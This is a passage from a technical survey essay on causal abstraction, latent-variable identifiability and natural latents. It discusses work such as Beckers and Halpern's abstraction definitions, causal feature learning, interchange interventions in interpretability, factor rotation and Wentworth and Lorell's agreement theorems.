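Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that you can carry it out. $\omega$ must also preserve order, meaning that if you can perform one detailed intervention on top of another, you must be able to do the same with their coarse versions. This fails, for example, if the coarse model keeps only the sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $X_1$ is normally 1. Setting $X_2$ to 0 fixes the sum at 1, and then setting $X_1$ to 0 as well fixes it at 0. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model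 but contradicts it in the coarse model.

Averages sometimes pass the test. If $n$ inputs affect $m$ outputs linearly, and each input has the same total effect $a$ on the outputs, then the average output equals $an/m$ times the average input, plus noise. Raising the average input by a given amount has the same effect on the average output whichever inputs you raise. If the inputs had different total effects, it would matter which ones you raised.

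### Repairs by Beckers and Halpern

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that this definition is too broad. If two unrelated models allow no interventions, and the background factors in each are certain to take one particular setting, then each model has only one possible outcome. Mapping each outcome to the other makes each model an exact transformation of the other.

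Their first repair is the uniform transformation, which has to work for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background factors. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) can't use this repair because its theory of causation is built on probabilities and can't define abstraction independently of them.

A uniform transformation still allows strange matches between interventions. Suppose that in one model $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and you can set only $X_1$. In another, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are unconnected, and you can only set both to the same value. If you match "set $X_1$" with "set both", each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although $X_1$ affects $X_2$ in only one of them. The coarse model can also contain variables with no counterpart in the detailed one.

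Beckers and Halpern therefore defined a $\tau$-abstraction, in which $\tau$ determines how interventions match. Each intervention fixes some variables and leaves a set of states possible. A detailed intervention matches a coarse one only if $\tau$ maps the set of detailed states onto exactly the set of coarse states. $\tau$ must also map at least one detailed state to each coarse state, which rules out the extra variables.

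Whether one model is a $\tau$-abstraction of another still depends on the list of allowed interventions. A strong $\tau$-abstraction removes this dependence by requiring a detailed counterpart for every coarse intervention, and by allowing every detailed intervention that has a coarse match. These requirements exclude some sensible models. Suppose the detailed variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves both energies free to take any value, so it matches doing nothing in the coarse model. But if the object has a mass of 1 kg, a speed of 1 m/s and a height of 1 m, setting its mass to 2 kg doubles the energies from 0.5 and 9.81 joules to 1 and 19.62. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction, though it is a $\tau$-abstraction if every allowed intervention sets all three detailed variables.

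The last definition, constructive abstraction, also requires each coarse variable to have a separate group of detailed variables. For example, 99 voters might fall into three groups of 33, with the members of each group responding alike to two campaign advertisements. The coarse model keeps each group's vote total and the winner. Beckers and Halpern expected this definition to be the most useful in practice. They also conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from technical exceptions. Wentworth argued that this conjecture was probably false.

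The redundancy condition is nearly the opposite of requiring separate groups. A constructive model of two chunks of gas could have a separate temperature for each chunk, and the two need not match. A natural latent is a single temperature that you can find from either chunk.

### Total cholesterol

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it gave conflicting results. Of the two main kinds of cholesterol, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so the effect of a diet depends on which kind it changes. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give invented numbers for a case like this. The population shares in the table follow from their assumption that 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL.

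| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Total cholesterol is somewhat useful for predicting risk. The average risk is 48%, and among people with a medium total it is 61%, because most of them have high LDL. But the effect of setting someone's total to medium depends on how you do it. The risk becomes 10% if you raise HDL and 80% if you raise LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They point out that a randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would measure the effect of whichever drug or diet the researchers used.

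Even a sufficient statistic can give wrong predictions after an intervention. Suppose nobody in the population had high HDL. You could then work out LDL exactly from total cholesterol, so total cholesterol would be a sufficient statistic for heart disease. If a new drug raised people's HDL, it would move them to a medium total and cut their risk to 10%, but the old data would predict 80%. Sufficiency covers only the cases that occur in the original distribution, and an intervention can create new ones.

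Some coarse variables do have definite effects. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for low, medium or high total cholesterol, regardless of how the total is made up. Setting total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone, so whether a variable's effect is ambiguous can depend on the outcome.

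*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that ambiguity is usual for large-scale variables, and that even the direction of causation can depend on what you can change. Suppose $X_1$ affects $Y_1$, and $Y_2$ affects $X_2$, but you look only at the average of the two $X$s and the average of the two $Y$s. If you can change only $X_1$, you will conclude that the $X$ average affects the $Y$ average, whereas if you can change only $Y_2$, you will conclude the reverse.

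### Approximate abstraction

Few coarse models in science are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure the error by comparing the two routes from a detailed intervention to a coarse outcome. They choose a distance between coarse states and take the worst case over all allowed interventions $i$ and background settings $u$:

$$\max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(\tau(M_L(u,i)),\; M_H(\tau_U(u),\omega_\tau(i))\big).$$

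$M_L$ is the detailed model, $M_H$ is the coarse model, and $\tau_U$ matches their background factors in the way that minimizes the error. When the error is zero, this definition reduces to the exact one.

The running example is El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. The detailed variables are wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid of locations. Earlier researchers had reduced these to one coarse wind variable and one coarse temperature variable. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The coarse model's predictions were informative but not exact.

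The worst case can be too strict. You could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no real heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore let you assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention, and then average over them. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) instead treats every detailed state that fits the coarse value as equally likely.

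In the cholesterol example, whether a medium total seems to prevent or cause heart disease depends on an assumption about how people reach it. If you weight the two ways of reaching it equally, the predicted risk is 45%, slightly below the population average. If you weight them by how common they are in the population, the predicted risk is 61%, well above the average. Whatever risk is predicted for a medium total, the true risk could differ from it by 35 percentage points or more.

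Wentworth and Lorell measure errors as averages in bits, which depend only on the joint distribution of the observables. This avoids having to choose a distance or a list of interventions, but it also means that a small error guarantees nothing about interventions.

### Natural latents and the direction of causation

Suppose Alice's dial reading $X_1$ and Bob's dial reading $X_2$ are each high or low with equal probability, and always agree. In one house, both dials are barometers that respond to the air pressure. In another, Bob's dial is wired to copy Alice's. The joint distribution of the two readings is the same in both houses, so the natural latent is also the same. It is the shared reading, which carries 1 bit of information. But pushing Alice's needle moves Bob's only in the second house. You therefore can't determine from a natural latent whether $X_1$ causes $X_2$ or both have a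 common cause.

You can recover the difference by including experiments in the data. Suppose someone sets Alice's needle at random on half the days, and her records show which days those were. If Bob's dial copies hers, the readings still always match, and the shared reading is an exact natural latent. If both dials are barometers, her reading doesn't help predict Bob's on those days. The two sets of records then have only half a bit of mutual information, and there is no exact natural latent. But the causal information then comes from the experiments, not from the definition of a natural latent.

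Natural latents avoid some ambiguity. A room with one superheated corner has no single temperature that you could find from any part of it, so if temperature is a natural latent, heating the room this way doesn't count as setting the temperature to 70°F. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL and LDL are independent, so their only natural latent is a constant, not total cholesterol. But redundancy doesn't remove all ambiguity. If two 20-bit strings have the same first ten bits, you can set those bits and still have to choose the other ten bits of each string, and some later effect may depend on them.

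Wentworth's telephone theorem and his generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem both use causal models, but only to represent which variables are independent given which others. Neither deals with interventions, that is, with what would happen if someone set a variable. Although he had reviewed Beckers and Halpern's paper, his later theorems with Lorell don't involve interventions either.

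### Causal partitions

You can also derive the coarse variables from the effects of interventions. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) does this for images that influence some behavior $T$. It partitions the images in two ways. The observational partition groups images that give the same prediction of $T$, $P(T \mid I = i)$. The causal partition groups images that have the same effect on $T$, $P(T \mid man(I = i))$, where $man$ means that you set the image yourself.

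In their example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes the behavior more likely. A vertical bar has no effect, but it appears whenever a hidden factor is present, and that factor also makes the behavior more likely. Suppose the behavior has a base rate of 10%, a horizontal bar adds 40 percentage points, and the hidden factor, which is present half the time, adds 30.

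| Bars in the image | Chance of the behavior if you observe the image | Chance if you show it yourself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal only | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 65% |

The observational partition has four groups and the causal partition has two, and you can get the causal one by merging observational groups. Chalupka and colleagues proved in their causal coarsening theorem that this is almost always possible. You can therefore sort the images using observations alone, run one experiment for each group, and merge the groups that have the same effect.

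"Almost always" excludes numerical coincidences. If the hidden factor also added 40 points, the behavior would be 50% likely given either an image with only a vertical bar or one with only a horizontal bar. The two images would be in the same observational group despite their different effects, and merging groups could not separate them.

The theorem fails as stated in the original paper, which fixes the observational partition first and then counts the exceptions. Under a fixed observational partition, two images that give the same prediction need not have the same effect. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) gives a 2017 version by Chalupka and colleagues that instead fixes the causal partition and the pattern of confounding (the hidden influences on both the image and the behavior). This version holds because images with different effects then give the same prediction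 only by coincidence.

Their follow-up, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), groups the effects as well as the causes. It also shows that the causal partition is the unique coarsest one that preserves everything about how the causes affect the effects. Any other partition either makes distinctions that don't matter or leaves the effects of some interventions ambiguous. Two scientists who knew the effect of every image and merged images with the same effect would therefore arrive at the same categories. The argument resembles the one for Lehmann and Scheffé's minimal sufficient statistic, with the effects of interventions in place of predictions. It has the same limitation, because the two scientists must be studying the same images and responses. Chalupka and colleagues trace their approach to computational mechanics, whose causal states involve no interventions.

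One test of an algorithm used a simulation of 100 neurons and 10,000 images. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons pulse together with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fired in a separate rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. The algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response, and correctly excluded this separate rhythm.

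The kind of image in this simulation is not an exact natural latent between image and response, because a bar sometimes produces no response. The four kinds are equally common, so identifying the kind takes 2 bits of information, of which the neurons' responses provide 1.22. The remaining 0.78 bits are a redundancy error. Causal partitions have no redundancy condition, so a variable fully qualifies as a cause even if you often can't infer it from its effects.

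### Do neural networks implement algorithms?

Causal abstraction is now most widely used in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose it as the field's theoretical foundation. The network is the detailed model, and the coarse model is an algorithm a researcher thinks the network may be using.

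Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. If the network works this way, some part of its internal activity should record whether the first pair matches. To test this, you run the network on one input and replace that part with its value from a second input. The network's output should then change as the algorithm's would if you made the same swap. This test is called an interchange intervention, and Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces it to work by Geiger and colleagues.

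Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually search for a way to transform a layer's activity before making the swap. They score the result by how often the output changes as predicted. Nearly all use linear transformations, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task under fairly mild conditions, so passing the test shows almost nothing. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that each layer can produce every output. Because the activity then identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated transformation can look up the input, work out what the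 algorithm's variables would be, and after a swap choose activity that gives the right output. The transformation is then carrying out the algorithm that the researcher wants to attribute to the network.

The proof only shows that such transformations exist, and they could be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained some and tested them on new examples. On the matching-pairs task, they reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. They also used language models that had to complete a sentence with the right name. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the answer is "Juana". Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the researchers could still align them with an algorithm for it. With random weights, models of every size gave a perfect match.

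Linear transformations were more informative. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only after training, and their accuracy rose as the model's did. But some concepts in neural networks appear to be nonlinear, so a researcher who allows only linear transformations may miss them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a transformation to allow.

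Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't limit the complexity of the function that extracts a latent either. If a network with random weights preserves all the information in its input, its activity mediates exactly between any parts of that input. By Theorem 1, that activity determines every exactly redundant latent over those parts, even though the network has learned nothing. The existence of a function that extracts a natural latent from a network is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept. Stronger evidence requires that the function be simple or that the network use the latent.

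### Factored space models

Causal abstraction puts each level of description in its own model because a single causal graph can't represent two levels properly. A graph is supposed to show two variables as independent exactly when their probabilities make them so. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this fails. Let $X$ be a list of measurements, $Y$ their average, and $Z$ the average plus some noise. Once you know either $X$ or $Y$, learning the other gives you no more information about $Z$. Any graph that shows both of these independences must also show $Z$ as independent of $X$ and $Y$ together, which is false.

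Leon Lang, one of the three critics of 2023, and other researchers propose a replacement. They describe the world as a set of independent factors, like separate coin tosses, and treat every variable as a function of those factors. One model can then include both the molecules of a gas and its temperature. A variable's history is roughly the set of factors you need to work it out. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap.

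For example, suppose one variable is the result of the first of two coin tosses and the other is whether the tosses match. If the coins are fair, the variables are independent, since a match has a probability of one half whichever way the first coin lands. But they aren't structurally independent, because both histories include the first toss. If the second coin lands heads 90% of the time, a match has a probability of 90% after a head and 10% after a tail, so the variables are dependent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. They also prove a version for independence conditional on a third variable.

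This would suit natural latents, since many of them, like the temperature of a gas, are functions of finer variables in the same system. But the theory does not single out a particular set of factors. Every distribution has a factored space model with one factor and may have many other such models, so two people who agree on all the probabilities could still divide the world into different factors.

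## Identifiability of latent variables

Statisticians have long known that two people can agree on all the probabilities and still divide the world into different factors. They call a model identifiable if the distribution of the observables fixes its latents, up to harmless changes such as relabeling. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, state the condition for a model with parameters $\theta$:

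$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

An ordinary model of a coin passes this test, because its only parameter is the probability of heads, which you can learn from enough tosses. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution and printing "heads" unless the number is negative. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 give heads 69% of the time, and so do a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. You can't learn which pair the program uses from any number of tosses.

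The study of latent variable identifiability is the academic field closest to Wentworth and Lorell's question. They mention factor models in psychology as one of their motivations but cite no work on identifiability.

### Factor rotation

Factor analysis explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. Suppose Alice explains school test scores by verbal ability $V$ and mathematical ability $M$, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In her model, a reading score is $0.8V$ plus noise and an algebra score is $0.8M$ plus noise. Bob prefers to think in terms of general ability $G$ and a leaning toward words $D$:

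$$G = \frac{V+M}{\sqrt2}, \qquad D = \frac{V-M}{\sqrt2}.$$

Bob's factors $G$ and $D$ are also independent and normal with variance 1. In his model, a reading score is $0.57G + 0.57D$ plus noise, and an algebra score is $0.57G - 0.57D$ plus noise. Both models give every set of scores the same probability, so no amount of test data can distinguish them. Any other rotation of the factors would fit equally well, because a scatter plot of two such factors is a round cloud that looks the same however it is rotated.

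The conditions for a natural latent don't distinguish the pair $V$ and $M$ from the pair $G$ and $D$. Suppose each student takes two long exams, each with many reading and algebra questions. Either exam is enough to estimate $V$ and $M$ quite precisely, and the two exams are independent given $V$ and $M$, so the pair is approximately a natural latent. The pair $G$ and $D$ is one too, because each pair determines the other. By Wentworth and Lorell's standard, Alice and Bob have the same latent, but a psychologist would say they have different theories of intelligence.

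The problem goes away if the factors aren't normal. Suppose $V$ and $M$ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A student with the highest possible $G$ must be at the top in both subjects, so $D$ is zero, but a student with an average $G$ could have a large $D$. Bob's factors are no longer independent, which violates his model's assumption. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich with proving in the 1950s that independent, non-normal factors can be recovered from linear mixtures, up to their order, sign and scale. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to separate mixed signals, such as several voices in one room.

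### Latent classes and the third view

If the latent is a class instead of a number, identifiability depends on how many observables you have. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the results of two tosses of a coin drawn from a bag. Alice believes the coin came from the bag in the earlier example, and Bob believes it came from a different one.

| | Alice's bag | Bob's bag |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing the heads-heavy coin | 50% | 40% |
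| Chance that it lands heads | 90% | 99% |
| Chance that the other coin lands heads | 10% | 17.3% |
| Two heads in two tosses | 41% | 41% |
| One head and one tail | 18% | 18% |
| Three heads in three tosses | 36.5% | 39.1% |

They agree about two tosses, but a third toss of the same coin separates them. In the 1970s Joseph Kruskal found a general condition under which three observables are enough. Suppose they are independent given a class with $r$ possible values. For each observable, write down its probabilities in each class as a row of numbers, and let $I_j$ be the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. If

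$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

the distribution fixes the size of every class and all its probabilities, up to swapping the labels. For three tosses of Alice's coin, each $I_j$ is 2, and the total of 6 is just enough.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) extended this to more observables by combining them into three groups. For $r$ classes, $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil + 1$ yes-or-no observables are enough, so two classes need 3 and a thousand need 21. Identifiability still fails for some parameters, such as when two classes have identical probabilities, but parameters picked at random have zero probability of being among these exceptions. This explained why statisticians had been able to use such models for decades, for example to identify bacteria, despite knowing that strict identifiability failed.

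With fewer observables, the failure can be hard to spot because counting parameters doesn't always reveal it. A model with three classes and four yes-or-no observables has 14 parameters, and the space of possible distributions has 15 dimensions. But the distributions that the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the parameters give the same distribution. Allman and colleagues also assume that the number of classes is known, and Bob may well not know it.

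### Nonlinear mixtures

A camera doesn't add up the position, shape and color of an object in a linear way. If the mixture can be any smooth, reversible function, independence is no longer enough to recover the factors, even when they aren't normal. Darmois gave the construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalized it in 1999. For any two observables, define

$$g(x_1,x_2) = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

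If $X_1$ is height and $X_2$ is weight, $g$ is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. It is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so it is independent of height, and together with height it determines weight. Height can therefore be treated as an independent component of the data. The same argument applies to weight, or to height plus half of weight. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call this absurd.

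They avoid this problem by also observing a variable that changes the distribution of the factors, such as the time, the country or the experimental subject. A percentile calculated in one country will probably not be independent of height in another, so each new country rules out more false solutions.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this into a theorem about variational autoencoders, a common type of neural network that compresses data into latents and learns to regenerate the data from them. They assume that the latents are independent given the extra variable $u$, that each follows an exponential family whose parameters depend on $u$, and that no two settings of the latents produce the same noise-free data. If there are $n$ latents with $k$ features each, $u$ must take at least $nk+1$ values that shift the parameters in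 sufficiently different ways. For example, five latents whose means and variances both change ($n=5$, $k=2$) would need at least 11 values.

If two models meet these conditions and give the same distribution, the features of their latents are the same up to a linear transformation. This transformation can usually be reduced to a reordering, so that, apart from the order, each latent is determined up to a function of itself. But if the latents are normal and only their means change, the rotation problem returns. In a simulation with five latents and 40 values of $u$, the average correlation between the true and recovered latents was above 0.95, while three similar networks that ignored $u$ failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew their claim about discrete data after finding an error in the proof.

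### What several views share

The identifiability result closest to redundancy uses several views of the same thing. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which depends on part of the patient's condition. The paper proves that you can recover the latents that any set of views share from each of those views alone, up to a smooth, reversible transformation of the whole block. The method trains one network per view, penalizing differences between the networks' outputs and rewarding high entropy. This is almost exactly how Gács and Körner defined K, as the highest entropy that a function of one variable can have while always matching a function of the other, except that the variables here are continuous.

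The shared block satisfies redundancy but may not satisfy mediation, because Yao and colleagues allow the private latents to depend on each other. Suppose two scans both show a fracture, and one also shows bone density while the other shows muscle mass. Older patients tend to have less of both, so the scans remain correlated even after you know about the fracture. When the private latents are independent given the shared block, the block is an exact natural latent, and the theorem provides a way to find it. The proof requires each view to be an invertible function of its latents, which excludes a thermometer that combines the temperature and its own error into one number.

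In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations can identify the concepts behind them without assumptions about the form of the distribution. When some classes aren't diverse enough, their theory still guarantees that as many concepts as local comparisons allow can be identified.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, study language models that work together. In their example, two models choose how to get to the airport. One picks the car because of speed and luggage, and the other picks the train because of speed and punctuality. The paper proves that speed, the shared consideration, can be separated from the private ones if the models' internal states vary enough and the recovered model uses as few connections as possible. The two language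 models are the observables here, rather than counterparts of Alice and Bob, because an outside observer sees the internal states of both, whereas Alice has to guarantee a translation without looking inside Bob.

### World models and the normal distribution

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) comes closer to a theorem about different minds. It analyzes a method that trains a network to give similar internal codes to related views, such as two frames of a video, while keeping the codes normally distributed. The paper assumes that the world's latents are independent, that each changes from one view to the next with some added noise, and that their overall distribution stays the same. If the latents are also normally distributed, the best possible code matches them up to a rotation or reflection.

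The proof splits each feature in the code into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If a latent has a correlation of $\rho$ between one view and the next, these parts have correlations of $\rho$, $\rho^2$ and $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$, the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A network that makes successive codes as similar as possible will therefore keep only the linear part.

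They also prove a converse, that among worlds satisfying their assumptions, only those with normal latents guarantee a linear code. Guaranteed recovery therefore requires normal latents here, although normality prevents recovery in factor analysis. The latents are still recovered only up to the same rotation.

The result tolerates imperfect training. If the network's loss is $\delta$ above the minimum and its covariances are off by at most $\varepsilon$, then some rotation or reflection $Q$ of the true latents $z$ satisfies

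$$E\|h(z) - Qz\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)},$$

where $h(z)$ is the code. For ten latents with $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.018$, the error is at most 0.11 out of a total variance of 10. In simulations the method recovered as many as 1,024 latents almost perfectly.

Two networks with quite different designs would therefore learn the same latents up to rotation if both reached the optimum in such a world, provided they had the same training objective and as many outputs as the world has latents. Klindt and colleagues say that identifiability is always a claim about both the world and the learner.

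### Is Theorem 2 an identifiability theorem?

Most of these theorems restrict Alice's and Bob's models in the same way, and many then recover every latent. Wentworth and Lorell's Theorem 2 allows Bob to use any mediating latent, but guarantees a translation only for natural latents.

When a coin is drawn from Alice's bag and tossed three times, the coin is identifiable but far from natural over single tosses. If Bob must use a latent with two values that makes all three tosses independent, then by Kruskal's theorem he will arrive at the same two coins as Alice. If he can use any mediator, he could choose the record of the first two tosses, which has four values. That record also makes the three tosses independent, but it leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about which coin Alice thinks was drawn.

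Kruskal's theorem fixes only the parameters, so Alice and Bob agree about which coins are in the bag but may not know which one they drew. After three tosses, an average of 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the drawn coin remains. Hyvärinen and colleagues make the same distinction for factor analysis, where knowing the parameters doesn't reveal the factors if the measurements are noisy. Redundancy limits this uncertainty about the latent variable's value.

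An exact natural latent is unique up to relabeling, so it is identifiable in the ordinary sense. Two observables are enough, because redundancy compensates for the lack of the third that would otherwise be needed. For example, if two fair bits always match, the only model with two classes is the one where the class equals the shared bit.

Theorem 2 can also be stated in the field's language. It concerns the family of all models that fit the data and have a mediating latent, and describes which latents every model in that family determines. This is a form of partial identifiability, which Yao and colleagues also accept. Kruskal's theorem and the theorems on nonlinear ICA don't imply Theorem 2, because their families exclude most of Bob's options. Theorem 2 doesn't imply them either, since it can't be used to choose between Alice's and Bob's theories of intelligence or to find the coins in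 the bag. It therefore complements these theorems. Because it allows Bob so much freedom, it gives no guarantee for many useful latents.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) lies between the two approaches. It gives a model a separate latent for each subset of the observables and scores the model by how little unnecessary information these latents contain. In a perfect condensation, you can work out each latent from any one of the observables it contributes to. If two models are perfect condensations of the same data, then the latent for any subset in one model, together with the latents for all larger sets that contain that subset, determines the corresponding combination in the other.

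*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* gives an example with 36 points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A natural latent over all the points can't include the center of one cluster, because points in the other clusters don't reveal it. A condensation can have a separate latent for each cluster's center and another for each group.

The post also proves that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations. The proof is correct for the version of the theorem it considers, in which both agents have natural latents. It doesn't cover the case where Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is an arbitrary mediator, and that case distinguishes Wentworth and Lorell's work from most of the identifiability literature.

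Perfect condensations are rare, and in *Research directions in condensation* Eisenstat describes the remaining work on approximate ones. One of his test cases is a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step. Two people could summarize the walk by its position at a few chosen times, then add more times to fill in the detail. If they choose different times, their latents won't match one to one, but a few of one person's latents will nearly determine each of the other person's latents. Eisenstat asks whether a theorem of this kind also holds for two physicists using different renormalization schemes on the Ising model near its critical temperature.

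## The claim that different minds arrive at the same concepts

Most of the older theories pick out something unique, but only after you have made certain choices. Two minds that make the same choices will therefore agree, though few of these theories include a second mind.

| Theory | What you choose in advance | What is unique | Do interventions matter? | Is there a second observer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
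| Minimal sufficient statistics | The data and the target | The statistic | No | No |
| Causal states | A time series | The states | No | No |
| Gács–Körner common information | Two observables | The block label | No | Yes, with different data |
| Wyner's common information | Two observables | The number of bits | No | Yes, as a second receiver |
| Information bottleneck | The data, the target and the exchange rate | The best trade-off between size and usefulness | No | No |
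| Renormalization | A model and a coarse-graining scheme | The large-scale behavior | No | No |
| Causal abstraction | Two models and the allowed interventions | Usually nothing | Yes | No |
| Identifiability | A family of models | The latents or their parameters | In some versions | Yes, with a model from the same family |
| Natural latents | Two or more observables | The natural latent, if one exists | No | Yes, with any mediating latent |

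(Relabeled versions of a variable count as the same here, and some identifiability theorems also allow rotations.)

Wentworth and Lorell allow Bob more freedom than the older theories do, but their theorems only establish when Alice's latent is a function of his. The theorems don't imply that either Alice or Bob will have any particular concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis relies on a longer argument for that.

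### The argument from noise

Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a mouse running from a cat to explain why minds with different goals might keep the same information. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading. It doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise wipes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. A dog chasing the cat, or a person calling it in for dinner, also needs to know the cat's position but not the movement of its hairs.

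The general argument goes like this:

1. Noise and chaos destroy most of the detail in one part of the world before it can affect distant parts. Physicists can calculate this for particular systems, such as the one-dimensional Ising chain. The telephone theorem doesn't prove it in general, because it holds even if everything survives.
2. What survives fits into a few short summaries. Renormalization explains this for many materials near a critical point, but Wentworth has no general theorem.
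3. These summaries are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this one example at a time.
4. Minds that have limited memory, or that have to cope with unreliable inputs, end up using these latents. This is an intuition.
5. If Alice uses a natural latent, it is a function of any latent that Bob uses to explain the same observables. This is a theorem.

The universality hypothesis depends mostly on the claim about limited and robust minds. A proof of that claim would be what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, which shows that systems under a given pressure, such as natural selection or a training method, develop a given property. In 2023 there was no selection theorem for natural abstractions, and the 2025 paper doesn't contain one. Besides their argument about limited bandwidth, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track the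 largest redundant latent.

When an exact natural latent exists, the older theories support both intuitions. The natural latent is then both the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the smallest summary of $X_1$ that keeps all its information about $X_2$, and Gács and Körner's block label, which is the most informative value that a system can compute from either observable alone.

Without an exact natural latent, the two pressures can lead to different summaries. For the line that flips one message in ten, a system that saves memory without making worse predictions will store Alice's toss. A system that must get the same answer from both ends can only use a constant. If it allows occasional mismatches, its summary depends on how many it allows.

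These results also assume that the system finds the best summary, although real minds have limited data and limited time to compute. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero's theorem about LeJEPA comes closer to a selection theorem for one training method, since it also holds for networks that have only nearly reached the optimum. But it doesn't show that training will get them that close.

### Dividing the world differently

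Natural latents depend on how you divide a system into observables. You can see this by adding numbers to Chan, Lang and Jenner's example of two particles that stay on the same side of a point. Suppose the particles are equally likely to be both about 10 cm to the left of the point or both about 10 cm to the right, and each position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The two positions share 1 bit of information, and the side they are on is a natural latent.

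We can also describe the same particles by their center of mass and the displacement from one to the other. The displacement depends only on the two errors, and because these are normally distributed with equal variance, it is independent of the center of mass. The new variables share no information, so their only natural latent is a constant.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of cause and effect strongly favors dividing the world into small patches of space and time. It makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches, and an evolving animal's senses won't usually deliver such mixtures. You can still describe each patch however you like, because relabeling its states doesn't change the information it shares with the others.

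One of the three critics doubted that locality rules out enough. You can reasonably describe many particles by their center of mass and their distances from it, even though the center of mass depends on all of them. Local changes can also produce variables that span the whole system if you mix each patch with its neighbor, then mix the results with their neighbors, and so on.

Wentworth's reply works best for creatures whose eyes and skin sample the world patch by patch, and less well for science. For example, physicists describe the vibrations of a crystal as waves that each involve every atom, because the waves barely affect each other, whereas neighboring atoms affect each other strongly.

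The problem may be limited, though. If Bob describes the particles by their center of mass, he still knows which side they are on, but the mathematics no longer singles out that information as natural. Wentworth and Lorell's argument also requires Alice and Bob to agree on only one way of dividing some of what they observe into two parts. Alice and Bob can disagree about the rest.

### Information that nobody can decode

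Wentworth and Lorell's theorems treat a scrambled copy of a latent as equivalent to the latent, even if nobody could unscramble it. The 2025 paper claims only that translation is possible "in principle", and agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

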